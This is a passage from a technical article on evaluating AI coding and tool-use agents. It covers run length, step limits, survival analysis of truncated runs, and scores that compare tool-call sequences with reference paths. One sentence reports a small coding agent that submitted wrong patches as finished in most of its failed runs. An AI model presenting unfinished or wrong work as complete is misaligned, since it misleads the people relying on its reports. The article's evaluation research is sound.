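The stopping rule alone can create a difference in length between failed and successful runs. RepairAgent, one of the agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, stops when it finds a fix or reaches 40 iterations. Its successful runs averaged 22 iterations and its failed runs 40, so practically every failure ran to the limit. Under such a rule, the length of failed runs depends mostly on the limit the developers set.

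AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch (a set of code changes), without running tests first. It therefore stops at the same point whether the patch is right or wrong. Bouzenia and Pradel found that its successful and failed runs had similar average lengths.

Other rules make failures short. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, ends a run at the first response without a tool call. Suppose the agent in Run 3 of the flight change had listed the flights and asked the customer which one to book. BFCL's rule would end the run there, as a failure with three calls. If the scaffold had relayed the customer's answer, the agent might have succeeded with four.

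Agents also differ in when they give up. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, a Qwen model used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts, and its failed runs averaged 48.5 minutes. Claude Haiku never ran out of time, and its failed runs averaged 7.7 minutes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent that submitted a wrong patch in 93% of its failed runs and hit the time limit in only 0.4%. Failed runs need not be long when the agent submits wrong work as finished.

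### What separates success from failure better than length

Runs of similar length can differ widely in what the agent does and whether it succeeds. One SWE-bench task needs a one-line fix to the way the web framework Django formats decimal numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both attempted it in SWE-agent, taking 37 and 36 actions respectively. Claude read the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 found the right file but edited repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

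*Beyond Resolution Rates* found similar patterns across its 19 agents. Agents that took more steps before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). The paper concludes that these features distinguish success from failure more consistently than length does, and suggests a monitor that flags runs with early edits.

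These correlations compare different agents, not one agent's successful and failed runs. The study found that agents hardly change their habits from task to task. Claude 3 Opus starts editing immediately regardless of patch size, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waits until about the tenth step. A monitor for early edits would therefore flag nearly all of Claude 3 Opus's runs and hardly any of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Better models may also read more before editing and fix more faults without the reading causing the fixes. Trae with a Doubao model solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing.

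Banerjee and Raichura tried to predict success from twelve features of a run, including its number of steps, its errors and repetitions, and the shares of searching, editing and testing. On 9,191 runs by six agents, the AUC was 0.690, modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Length alone predicts success about as well for the median agent in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, where Cliff's δ of 0.388 converts to an AUC of (1 + 0.388)/2 = 0.694. The comparison is rough because the agents and runs differ, and much of length's predictive power comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

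Repetition seems a more specific sign of trouble. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled each pair of consecutive actions and recorded how often the second repeated the first.

| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |

*Reveree* (2026) found much the same when agents had to work out how unfamiliar programs operate. Failed runs repeated commands and reanalysed the whole program, while successful runs moved on to writing a script that solved the problem. Neither study holds the task constant, so harder tasks could explain some of the repetition. Bouzenia and Pradel also had only about ten successful runs per agent.

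The table uses shares because counts would favour short runs. Checking whether something happened at least once in a run has the same problem. Bouzenia and Pradel report that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained an action that didn't match the agent's stated reasoning, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. But the failed runs were nearly twice as long. If every iteration had the same 1.4% chance of such a mismatch, whether or not the run succeeded, one would appear in 27% of runs with 22 iterations and 43% of runs with 40. A good part of the difference could therefore come from length alone.

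### Small patches that no agent got right

Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, 12 need changes to only one file and at most ten lines. Human annotators had estimated that four of these 12 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

The study compared these tasks with 25 that every agent solved and that had similarly small patches. The average number of changed lines was 4.75 for the unsolved tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Of 90 features tested, five differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The clearest difference was in the number of failing tests that a correct fix must make pass, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it no longer held when the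 study looked only at patches of five lines or fewer.

Reading the runs showed that the best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but its fix was still wrong. The study attributes the failure in ten tasks to poor judgement about where in the program the change belonged.

One of these tasks concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some high-definition screens. Each time a program saves and reloads the figure, the library doubles the resolution again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the task and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display, which was the wrong part of the library to change.

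The study's explanation may not cover every case. In one task, the reference solution differs from the fix proposed in the fault report, so an agent that followed the report would fail. The tests may also reject some reasonable solutions.

Treating these tasks as beyond the agents' ability is also risky. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time. If each of the 19 agents had a 10% chance of solving a task, all of them would fail it 14% of the time. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, so current agents may well solve some of the twelve tasks.

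## How does a limit on steps change the results?

Benchmarks usually stop a run after a set number of calls or turns. A truncated run shows only that the agent hadn't finished by then. It might have succeeded on the next call, or made another hundred without getting anywhere. If a benchmark counts truncated runs as failures, its success rate is really the rate of success within a budget:

success within b = share of runs that reach the goal in at most b calls

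The success rate within a step limit is a reasonable thing to measure, since anyone paying for an agent's calls will limit how long it runs. But evaluators need to state the limit, because the ranking of two agents can depend on it.

### Rankings that change with the limit

Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A solves 50 by call 20 and no more after that. B solves 40 by call 20 and a total of 70 by call 60. A is ahead by ten tasks with a limit of 20 calls, and B is ahead by twenty with a limit of 60. If B solves its later tasks at an even pace, it catches up with A at about call 33, so A would score higher on a benchmark with a limit of 30 calls, and B would score higher with a limit of 40.

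A success-by-budget curve, which plots the share of runs that succeed within b calls against b, shows both results. If a benchmark reports only one limit, the share of truncated runs helps show whether a higher limit could change the result. Suppose A ended all its failed runs itself by call 20, while B's other 60 runs were still going. A higher limit might then help B but couldn't help A.

*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind between two systems that store past conversations for an agent to look up. HippoRAG returns evidence in a single lookup, while LiCoMemory lets the agent search in several steps. The table shows the share of 2,000 questions that the model Qwen3-8B answered correctly within a given number of lookups, with 400 irrelevant conversations in the store.

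| Lookups allowed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| LiCoMemory | 52.2% | 53.6% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG does better than LiCoMemory with two or three lookups, but worse with five. Training can have a similar effect. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated office work and tested it on 79 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Its final score rose from 65.75 to 73.65, but it needed more turns than before to reach 50. With a tight enough limit on turns, the training might have appeared to make the model worse.

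### Three ways to vary the limit

The most direct method is to rerun the agent under each limit. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *EpiBench*, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question. Each of the benchmark's 102 episodes is a chain of questions about figures and tables in research papers, and the agent succeeds only if it answers all of them correctly. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 calls increased success and sharply reduced failures caused by the limit, but raising it from 10 to 15 changed both only slightly.

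Dong and colleagues conclude that beyond about ten calls, agents fail mainly because they misread or fail to combine the evidence. That seems right for most of the failures, since even the best model, GPT-5.2, completed only 39.6% of episodes at the default limit of ten steps. But with 102 episodes, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain from the last five calls. The limit is also less strict than it looks, because an agent that runs out of steps gets one more response in which to answer.

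Letting every run finish and applying the limits afterwards takes fewer runs. One set gives the whole curve of score against limit, up to the limit used in the original runs. Wei and colleagues did this for 406 office tasks at limits of 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns. A run adds nothing to the curve until it ends and then adds its final score, so the curve can never fall. GPT-6 Astra reached an average score of 40 out of 100 within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18 and Kimi-K2.5 within 42. Kimi's figure reflects its low final score of 40.4 as much as its speed.

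Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also gave credit for unfinished work in *SceneActBench*, where agents use the 3D editor Blender to match pictures or videos. The team scored saved states of the work at limits from 10 to 150 steps, so a score can fall if the agent spoils something it had right. When agents had to reproduce how an object's parts open and close, the change in score from 10 to 150 steps ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and the order of the eleven systems changed. The top three systems in the benchmark's main ranking are only 1.5 points apart, so the choice of limit could easily decide which comes first.

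The third method is to tell the agent its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. They mainly used AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday requests by writing code that calls simulated apps. The information alone didn't help much. With a budget of 36 steps and without further training, Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 4 billion parameters succeeded within budget on only 37% and 19% of tasks.

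Training with a penalty for exceeding the step budget improved this and also changed how many app calls the agents made per step. In runs that stayed within a budget of 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32 steps. A model trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The same 10-step limit therefore allowed the budget-trained model nearly twice as many calls as the model trained on success alone.

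Lamb and colleagues also measured compliance, the share of runs that end within the budget when nothing cuts them off. An agent can comply perfectly by giving up at once, so compliance means little without the success rate. A reward of −1 for any run that went over budget generally gave the highest compliance. But its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for a reward that gave nothing for successes that went over budget.

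### Why the methods disagree

Rerunning an agent with a step limit should give the same results, apart from chance, as cutting off existing runs at that limit, provided the agent doesn't know about the limit and the scaffold simply ends the run there. The results differ when the limit changes what the agent does.

A second experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests how large the difference can be. In their original runs with LiCoMemory, a low step limit kept every run to at most two lookups, and Qwen3-8B answered 61.5% of questions correctly. They then reran the 4,485 of 10,000 runs that had made exactly two lookups, this time with a limit of six steps. In the updated results, the share of questions answered correctly within two lookups fell to 52.8%, while the total share answered correctly rose only to 63.2%. In all, 3,765 runs went past two lookups, for a net gain of 171 correct answers.

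The same agent scores 61.5% when it can make only two lookups and 52.8% when it can make more but the evaluator discards answers given after the second. Under the low limit, the model presumably had to answer with what it had found, and it was often right. With a higher limit, it kept searching, and many of its correct answers came too late to count. The largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, rarely made more than two lookups, so its success rate within two hardly changed (from 80.97% to 80.94%).

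This casts doubt on the reversal between HippoRAG and LiCoMemory, because Shao and colleagues applied the two-lookup limit after the runs had finished. LiCoMemory's results with Qwen3-8B barely depend on how much irrelevant material is in the store. If the agent had been made to answer after two lookups, LiCoMemory would therefore probably have scored around 61% in that comparison too, ahead of HippoRAG's 58.2%. HippoRAG is the better choice for a user who discards late answers without warning the agent, but probably not for one who makes the agent answer after two lookups.

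Telling the agent its budget can also change the result. Shao and colleagues did not tell the agent because that would change its behaviour as well as the scoring rule. That is a good reason in a study of the scoring rule, but a user who plans to show the agent its budget needs to know how it behaves with that information.

The flight change shows how the methods differ when the task requires an action. Run 2's first four calls are A, C, B and E, and they leave the booking unchanged. The run therefore fails whether the scaffold stops it after four calls or the evaluator cuts the finished run to that length. Letting the agent send one last message to the customer wouldn't help. An agent that knew it had only four calls might have skipped the loyalty lookup (E) and gone straight to D.

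### Estimating success from truncated runs

Runs on the same benchmark often stop at different points. One reaches a token limit after six calls, another reaches the call limit after fifteen, and a server crash ends a third. Statisticians call such runs censored because they were cut off before anyone could see when or how they would have ended. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can use these runs without treating them as failures.

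Suppose an agent makes six runs on similar tasks. Three succeed, at calls 4, 8 and 12. One gives up at call 10, meaning that the agent ends the run without reaching the goal. A token limit stops one at call 6, and the call limit stops the last at call 15. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still going after call t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all calls i up to t

where nᵢ is the number of runs still under observation just before call i and dᵢ is the number that end there of their own accord. To estimate the share that have succeeded, we add up S(just before call i) × sᵢ/nᵢ, where sᵢ is the number of successes at call i. The share that have given up follows in the same way.

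| Call | Runs under observation | Event | Still going | Succeeded | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | success | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | token limit | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | success | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| 10 | 3 | gives up | 42% | 38% | 21% |
| 12 | 2 | success | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 15 | 1 | call limit | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The run that hit the token limit counts towards the total until call 6. After that, the calculation splits that run's weight of 1/6 equally among the four runs still going, so each of them counts for 5/24 instead of 4/24. The success rate by call 12 is therefore 4/24 + 5/24 + 5/24 = 58%.

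Success and giving up are competing endings, because each rules out the other. Treating the run that gave up as censored would wrongly assume that it could still have succeeded later. It would also pass that run's weight on to the two remaining runs and raise the estimate to 69%.

| Treatment of the six runs | Success by call 12 |
|---|---|
| Count truncated runs as failures | 50% |
| Treat success and giving up as competing endings | 58% |
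| Treat giving up as censoring | 69% |
| Leave out truncated runs | 75% |

If every run has the same call limit and nothing else stops a run early, the competing-endings estimate equals the share of runs that succeeded within the budget, for every budget up to the limit. The extra calculation is worthwhile only when runs are cut off at different points. Even then, it gives no estimate beyond the longest run.

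Counting wrong answers separately from runs that exceed the limit is useful even without this calculation. With the model Qwen3-32B, two other memory systems in Shao and colleagues' study, MemOS-text and MemOS-Tree, had similar success rates within two lookups (2.8% and 2.4%). But MemOS-text went past two lookups on 69.0% of questions, while MemOS-Tree led to a wrong answer within two on 93.2%. A higher limit might help MemOS-text but could do little for MemOS-Tree.

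### When truncated runs differ from the rest

The 58% estimate assumes that the run stopped at call 6 was as likely to succeed as the others still going at that point. This is reasonable if a server crashed at random. It is doubtful if the run hit a token limit, which tends to stop runs that are going in circles or opening huge files, and even more doubtful if a person cancelled the run because it looked hopeless. If that run would never have succeeded, the share of successes by call 12 is 50%.

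When the reason for stopping is suspect, reporting a range is safer. The eventual success rate is 3/6 (50%) if both truncated runs would have failed and 5/6 (83%) if both would have succeeded. The range is wide because a third of the runs are truncated, and it narrows as fewer runs reach a limit.

Long runs seem to succeed less often than short ones. In the LiCoMemory results with 400 irrelevant conversations, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 85% of the runs that ended within two lookups, but in only 28% of the longer runs. An evaluator who saw only the first two lookups and assumed that unfinished runs would succeed as often as finished ones would predict an overall success rate of 85%, when the actual rate was 63%. With MemOS-Tree, the same model went past two lookups on 30.2% of questions, but raising the limit from two to six increased its success rate only from 1.6% to 1.8%.

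Pooling tasks with different limits causes a related problem. If easy tasks have a limit of 10 calls and hard ones a limit of 60, every run still going after call 10 is on a hard task. The Kaplan–Meier calculation would then use only runs on hard tasks to estimate how the truncated runs on easy tasks would have continued. Estimating each group of tasks separately avoids this.

### One limit for all tasks or a limit for each

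A single limit leaves very different amounts of slack. Suppose that one task requires 4 calls and another requires 40.

| Rule | Limit on the 4-call task | Limit on the 40-call task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calls for every task | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 times the required length | 6 | 60 |
| 1.5 times the required length, plus 4 | 10 | 64 |

If every task has a limit of 50 calls, an agent can waste 46 on a task that needs 4, but only 10 on a task that needs 40. The limit therefore favours agents that waste few calls on long tasks, and it hides waste on short ones. It also makes long tasks look harder than they are, because a run that needs a few retries may hit the limit.

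A limit proportional to the required length, such as the DetourBench benchmark's 1.5 times the shortest route, gives every task the same relative slack but leaves only two spare calls on the 4-call task. An agent that always spends five calls looking around before it starts would fail every 4-call task and pass every 40-call one, if it made no other detours. Proportional limits therefore favour agents with little fixed overhead. Adding a few calls to every limit, as in the last row, seems a sensible compromise, because even a short task may involve a failed call or a wrong first guess.

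A limit set by judgement can also be too low. In the main ranking of SceneActBench, Zhao and colleagues allow 30 to 80 steps, depending on the type of task. On one task with a limit of 30, finding the camera position that reproduces a picture, no system scores above 34.5 out of 100. Scores on this task rose by an average of 51.3 points between 10 and 150 steps, so the average at 150 steps must be at least 51.3. The low scores in the main ranking are therefore partly due to the limit.

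A tight limit also affects some agents much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its allowed steps on average and GPT-5.4 at medium effort used 32.8%, though their overall scores were nearly equal (48.9 and 48.7). Lower limits would probably cut short far more of Claude's runs than GPT-5.4's.

Proportional limits are also only as reliable as the required length. Run 2 of the flight change succeeds with six calls. Under a limit of 1.5 times the required length, it passes with the author's required length of four, which allows six calls. An exact search would give a required length of three, which lowers the limit to 4.5, so the same run would fail.

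## How can a run be compared with a reference sequence of another length?

A step limit uses only the number of calls in a reference trajectory. Evaluators can also compare the calls themselves: which ones the run shares with the reference, whether they come in the same order and whether their arguments match. But a run and its reference often differ in length, so with any method, evaluators have to decide how much to penalize an extra or missing call.

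In the flight change, the reference sequence is A B C D. Run 1 (A B C D) and Run 2 (A C B E C D) succeed, and Run 3 (A B C) fails. Yet Run 3 ranks above Run 2 on several widely used scores.

### Rules that accept or reject a run

Exact match accepts a run only if its sequence of tools is identical to the reference. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers this as strict mode in its agentevals package, along with three looser modes. Strict mode is useful when, for example, an agent must look up a policy before authorising an action. Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order, which suits independent lookups such as the weather and the events in a city. Superset mode requires every reference call and allows others. Subset mode allows only calls that appear in the reference but doesn't require all of them.

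| Rule | Run 1 (succeeds) | Run 2 (succeeds) | Run 3 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | accept | reject | reject |
| Unordered | accept | reject | reject |
| Superset | accept | accept | reject |
| Subset | accept | reject | accept |

Superset mode scores all three runs correctly, but it would also accept a run that made the four calls and then cancelled the booking. Subset mode scores Run 2 and Run 3 incorrectly. LangChain suggests subset mode for checking that an agent made no unnecessary calls, which makes sense only for runs that reached the goal.

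### Scores that give partial credit

Inclusion, also called recall, is the share of reference calls that appear in the run. Precision is the share of the run's calls that appear in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).

F1 depends on how it treats repeats. *SkillGraph* (2026) and *GRAFT* (2026), two studies of how models plan sequences of tools, compare sets, so a tool counts once however often the agent calls it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, a benchmark of financial questions, also compute F1 over the full list of calls with repeats. If M calls match, the reference has n calls and the run has m, then

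F1 over repeated calls = 2M / (n + m)

The score is the number of matches divided by the average of the two lengths. Run 2 gets 2 × 4/(4 + 6) = 0.80, and Run 3 gets 2 × 3/(4 + 3) = 0.86.

The number of matches depends on how a program pairs the calls. *M^3-Bench* (2025) counts matched pairs, so each reference call can match only one of the agent's calls. The formulas in *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to use a calculator, count a call as correct if it matches any required call. Their matching rule includes the call's position. Without that condition, both flight searches in Run 2 would count as correct, and the run's precision would be 5/6 instead of 4/6.

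Even one-to-one pairing can miss matches. Suppose the reference has two flight searches, one that may use 9 or 10 May and one that must use 9 May. The agent searches for 9 May and then for 10 May. A program that takes the first available match may pair the agent's first search with the flexible one. The agent's second search then has no match, because the remaining reference search must use 9 May, so the program finds one match where two are possible. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *AuditKIT*, reviewed the code of several evaluation tools and found this greedy pairing in BFCL, DeepEval and agentevals. Their own library searches for the pairing with the most matches.

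Unlike these scores, the longest common subsequence depends on the order of calls. It is the longest series of calls that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Run 2 contains A B C D if we skip the first C and the E, so the subsequence has a length of four. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a study of agents that follow customer-service workflows, divides this length by the length of the reference.

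*RS-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on satellite images, has a similar in-order score but finds matches by scanning the run for the earliest remaining occurrence of each reference call. Its score can differ widely from one based on the longest common subsequence. On a run of B C D A, the scan matches the A at the end and finds nothing after it, for a score of 0.25. The longest common subsequence is B C D, which gives 0.75.

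Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Run 2 is two edits from the reference and Run 3 is one. *GRAFT* divides the distance by the length of the longer sequence. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 for Run 2 and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for Run 3.

Some benchmarks also measure how far a run follows the reference before the first difference. *RS-Claw* counts matching positions up to the length of the shorter sequence. Run 2 differs from the reference at its second call and scores 1/4, while Run 3 scores 3/3.

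| Score | Run 1 (succeeds) | Run 2 (succeeds) | Run 3 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 over sets | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 over repeated calls | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Common subsequence / longer sequence | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Edit similarity, using the longer sequence | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Matching start / shorter sequence | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

### Why the failed run scores higher

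These scores give every call the same weight. Run 2 has two extra calls, which did no harm. Run 3 lacks only the call that changes the booking.

The same thing happens with longer references. Suppose the reference has n calls. A successful run that makes all of them in order, plus e harmless extra calls, has a common subsequence score of n/(n + e) when we divide by the longer sequence. A failed run that omits one call gets (n − 1)/n. The failed run scores higher whenever

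e > n/(n − 1)

When the reference has three or more calls, two harmless extra calls therefore lower the score more than leaving out the one call that matters. This three-call threshold is the same for edit similarity and for F1 over repeated calls.

A perfect match doesn't guarantee success either. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price and a search algorithm finds the cheapest sequence of calls that reaches the goal. On the shorter tasks, GPT-5 followed that sequence exactly in 95.5% of cases but gave the correct answer in only 92.1%, so in at least 3.4% of cases it made the right calls and still gave a wrong answer.

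Evaluators should therefore check success separately and use matching scores to describe how a run differed from the reference. Arora and colleagues take the same view of the matching scores in their library.

### How length affects each score

Suppose that each reference call has a 95% chance of appearing correctly in the run, independently of the others, and that the agent makes no extra calls. The first three rows show the average scores at three reference lengths. The last row shows the score of a run that makes every call except the final one.

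| Reference calls | 3 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 86% | 60% | 13% |
| Share completed before the first error | 90% | 76% | 41% |
| Inclusion | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Common subsequence / longer sequence, last call missing | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An agent that is equally accurate on every call is less likely to match the reference exactly as tasks get longer. With partial credit, missing one essential call lowers the score less in a longer task. Adding longer tasks to a benchmark could therefore lower the exact-match rate and raise the average similarity for the same kind of failure.

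Results on TRAJECT-Bench look different. On its simple parallel requests, He and colleagues report an inclusion of 85.5% for Claude 4. If tools matched independently at that rate, exact match would be 63% with three tools and 21% with ten, but the overall exact match was 84.6%. Every exact match has full inclusion, so the other 15.4% of runs must have included only about 6% of their reference tools on average. Those runs seem to have failed completely, perhaps because the program couldn't read the model's output. On the hard requests, the runs without an exact match included about 40% of their reference tools. Reporting both inclusion and exact match lets readers tell near misses from complete failures.

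The choice of divisor matters as much as the choice of score. The next table divides the length of the longest common subsequence by each of three lengths and adds two extreme runs.

| Run | Divided by the reference | Divided by the run | Divided by the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2, six calls | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Run 3, three calls | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 40 calls that include A B C D in order | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
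| A alone | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Dividing the number of matching calls by the length of the reference ignores extra calls, so an agent can get full marks by trying everything. If we divide by the length of the run instead, an agent can get full marks by stopping after one correct call, because missing calls are ignored. Dividing by the longer of the two penalises both extra and missing calls, but readers can't tell from the score which occurred. Reporting the first two scores side by side seems better.

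Edit distance makes long runs look worse if it isn't divided by length. On the longest tasks in CostBench, Qwen3-14B's runs were on average 5.6 edits from the cheapest route, and Qwen3-8B's were 3.2. After Qian and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger model was slightly closer, at 81% compared with 83%. It had presumably made more calls, which gave it more chances to differ from the route.

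### Matching the arguments

Suppose an agent makes the calls A B C D but moves the customer to a morning flight, which is the wrong one. Every score based on tool names is still perfect. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a map analysis benchmark, adds a separate measure of tool settings because name-based scores miss this kind of error.

Methods for scoring arguments penalise the same mistake differently. Suppose the four calls have seven arguments in all: the booking reference, the fare class, three for the flight search and two for the change. If only the flight number in the last call is wrong, *Agent WARPP*'s method gives 6/7, or 86%, because it counts individual arguments. *RS-Claw* requires the name and all the arguments of a call to match and stops at the first mismatch, so it gives 3/4. If the mistake were in the first call instead, *Agent WARPP*'s score would still be 86%, but *RS-Claw*'s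 would be zero.

An argument score also depends on which calls it covers. On TRAJECT-Bench's hard requests, Claude 4 has an argument score of 79.4% but an inclusion of 66.8%. The argument score apparently covers only the tools that the agent chose correctly. If it covered every reference tool, it couldn't exceed inclusion, because a missing tool has no correct arguments. Multiplying the two scores suggests that Claude 4 got both the tool and its arguments right for roughly 53% of the reference calls.

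Good runs can fail if their arguments must match the reference exactly. For example, if flights 218 and 224 would both suit the customer but the reference contains 218, a run that books 224 fails. BFCL handles such cases with a list of accepted values for each argument. LangChain's package requires identical arguments by default but lets evaluators change the rule.

### When several routes are valid

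The main objection to reference sequences is that most tasks have more than one good solution. Results on TRAJECT-Bench support this. GPT5-mini gave correct final answers to 38.0% of the hard requests but matched the reference tools exactly on only 15.5%, so more than half of its correct answers must have come from runs that used different, extra or fewer tools. Some of these answers may have come from the model's own knowledge.

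CostBench intentionally distinguishes completing a task from exactly matching the cheapest route. GPT-4o completed 90.3% of the shorter tasks but took the cheapest route on only 13.7%. Between the shortest and longest tasks, GPT-5's exact match rate fell from 95.5% to 74.8%, while its completion rate barely changed (92.1% to 91.6%). Reading exact match as a success rate would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 failed many more of the longest tasks.

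An evaluator can store several references and keep the best score, as Arora and colleagues' library allows. This helps when an agent takes a different route without extra calls, but Run 2 has two extra calls. If we add A C B D as a second reference, the run is still two edits away and its edit similarity remains 0.67. Keeping the best score also favours tasks with more references, since a new reference can raise the score but never lower it.

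The source of the references can also affect scores. In FinTrace, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task, a model judge chose the best of the three runs, and experts then reviewed it. Those three models also have the highest F1 scores of the 13 that Cao and colleagues tested. They may simply be the strongest, but a model has an advantage when its own runs serve as references.

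A second option is to specify only the order that matters. For the flight change, a graph with four arrows is enough to show that A comes before B and C, and that both come before D. The number of possible orders can grow quickly with length. Ten independent calls have 3,628,800 possible orders, and one graph covers them all.

*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks from graphs of this kind. Each node represents an operation that several tools may be able to perform, such as finding a company or retrieving its accounts. With such a graph, evaluators wouldn't need to remove duplicate tools as TRAJECT-Bench did.

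We can score a run by the share of arrows it satisfies. Run 2 satisfies all four, and Run 3 satisfies two because it never reaches D. This ranks the runs correctly, but the score doesn't include extra calls, so we need to count those separately. A single graph also can't describe a completely different route, such as cancelling the booking and making a new one.

### CORE's acceptable paths

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) allows for both different routes and harmless extra calls. It describes each task as a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the calls that lead from one state to another. A call that moves the task to a new state is progress. A call that leaves the state unchanged, such as a repeated lookup, is harmless, and CORE drops it from the run. A call that the automaton doesn't allow in the current state counts as harmful and stays in the run.

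CORE then compares the shortened run x with every acceptable path y that has no harmless repeats or harmful calls, and it keeps the highest score. If d is the edit distance between x and y, and |x| and |y| are their lengths, the score is

path correctness = 1 − 2d / (|x| + |y| + d)

Suppose the automaton for the flight change requires A first, then B and C in either order, then D, and allows the loyalty lookup E at any time. In Run 2, E and the second C change nothing, so CORE drops them, leaving A C B D, which is an acceptable path and scores 1.00. Run 3 is one edit from A B C D and scores 1 − 2/(3 + 4 + 1) = 0.75, so the successful run now ranks first.

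The improvement comes from dropping the harmless calls. Without that step, the formula would give Run 2 a score of 0.67 and Run 3 a score of 0.75, the same as dividing by the longer sequence. The result also depends on whoever wrote the automaton having anticipated E. If they hadn't, E would count as harmful and Run 2 would score 0.80.

Authors also have to decide which lookups are required. If the automaton treated every lookup as harmless, an agent that guessed a flight number and went straight to D could get full marks. In one of CORE's tasks, an agent had to check whether a rule was part of the terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced the rule without checking, but the final state was still correct. CORE scored the run 0.50, whereas BFCL's check of the final state gave no penalty.

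Repeating an action is different from repeating a lookup. When an agent sent the same urgent message three times, CORE counted the second and third as harmful. (The paper gives this run a path score of 0.50, but its formula gives 0.33.)

In CORE's simulated worlds, path scores are often much lower than success rates. In the legal compliance and web browsing worlds, every run reached the correct final state, but average path correctness was 0.41 and 0.45. Michelakis and colleagues attribute this to skipped checks and wandering searches. A low score doesn't distinguish between the two, although a skipped legal check is usually more serious than an unnecessary page view. The eight models tested were small or inexpensive and dated from 2025 or earlier, so stronger agents may show a smaller gap.

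Path correctness still depends on length. Omitting one call from a path of n calls lowers the score by 1/n, so skipping the legal check lowered it by 0.50 on a path of two calls. In a task with six calls, a robot arm failed to open its gripper before picking up a box. This lowered the score by only 0.17, though it isn't obviously less dangerous than skipping the legal check.

A more lenient version of the score has another problem with length. This version replaces a harmful call with a harmless one and adds the repaired run to the references. In the paper's example, the run A B X C scores 0.75 against A B C and 0.78 against the repaired sequence A B B C. Both references are one edit away from the run, so the score rises only because the second reference is longer.

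The main practical obstacle is the manual work, since people checked a separate automaton for every task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds automata from example runs in milliseconds, without manual work. Their main use there is to predict an agent's next step or its failure, and using them as a standard of correctness would be riskier. Suppose each state records only the last call. An automaton built from Runs 1 and 2 would allow C after A, as in Run 2, and D after C, as in both runs. It would therefore accept A C D, which skips the fare rules, although neither run skipped them.

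### Judging a run without a reference

Evaluators can also have a language model judge a run without a reference. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that listing every valid route is too expensive, but that a model judges a run poorly when given only a long log. Their method, TRACE, first puts each call, its arguments and its result into a structured list called an evidence bank.

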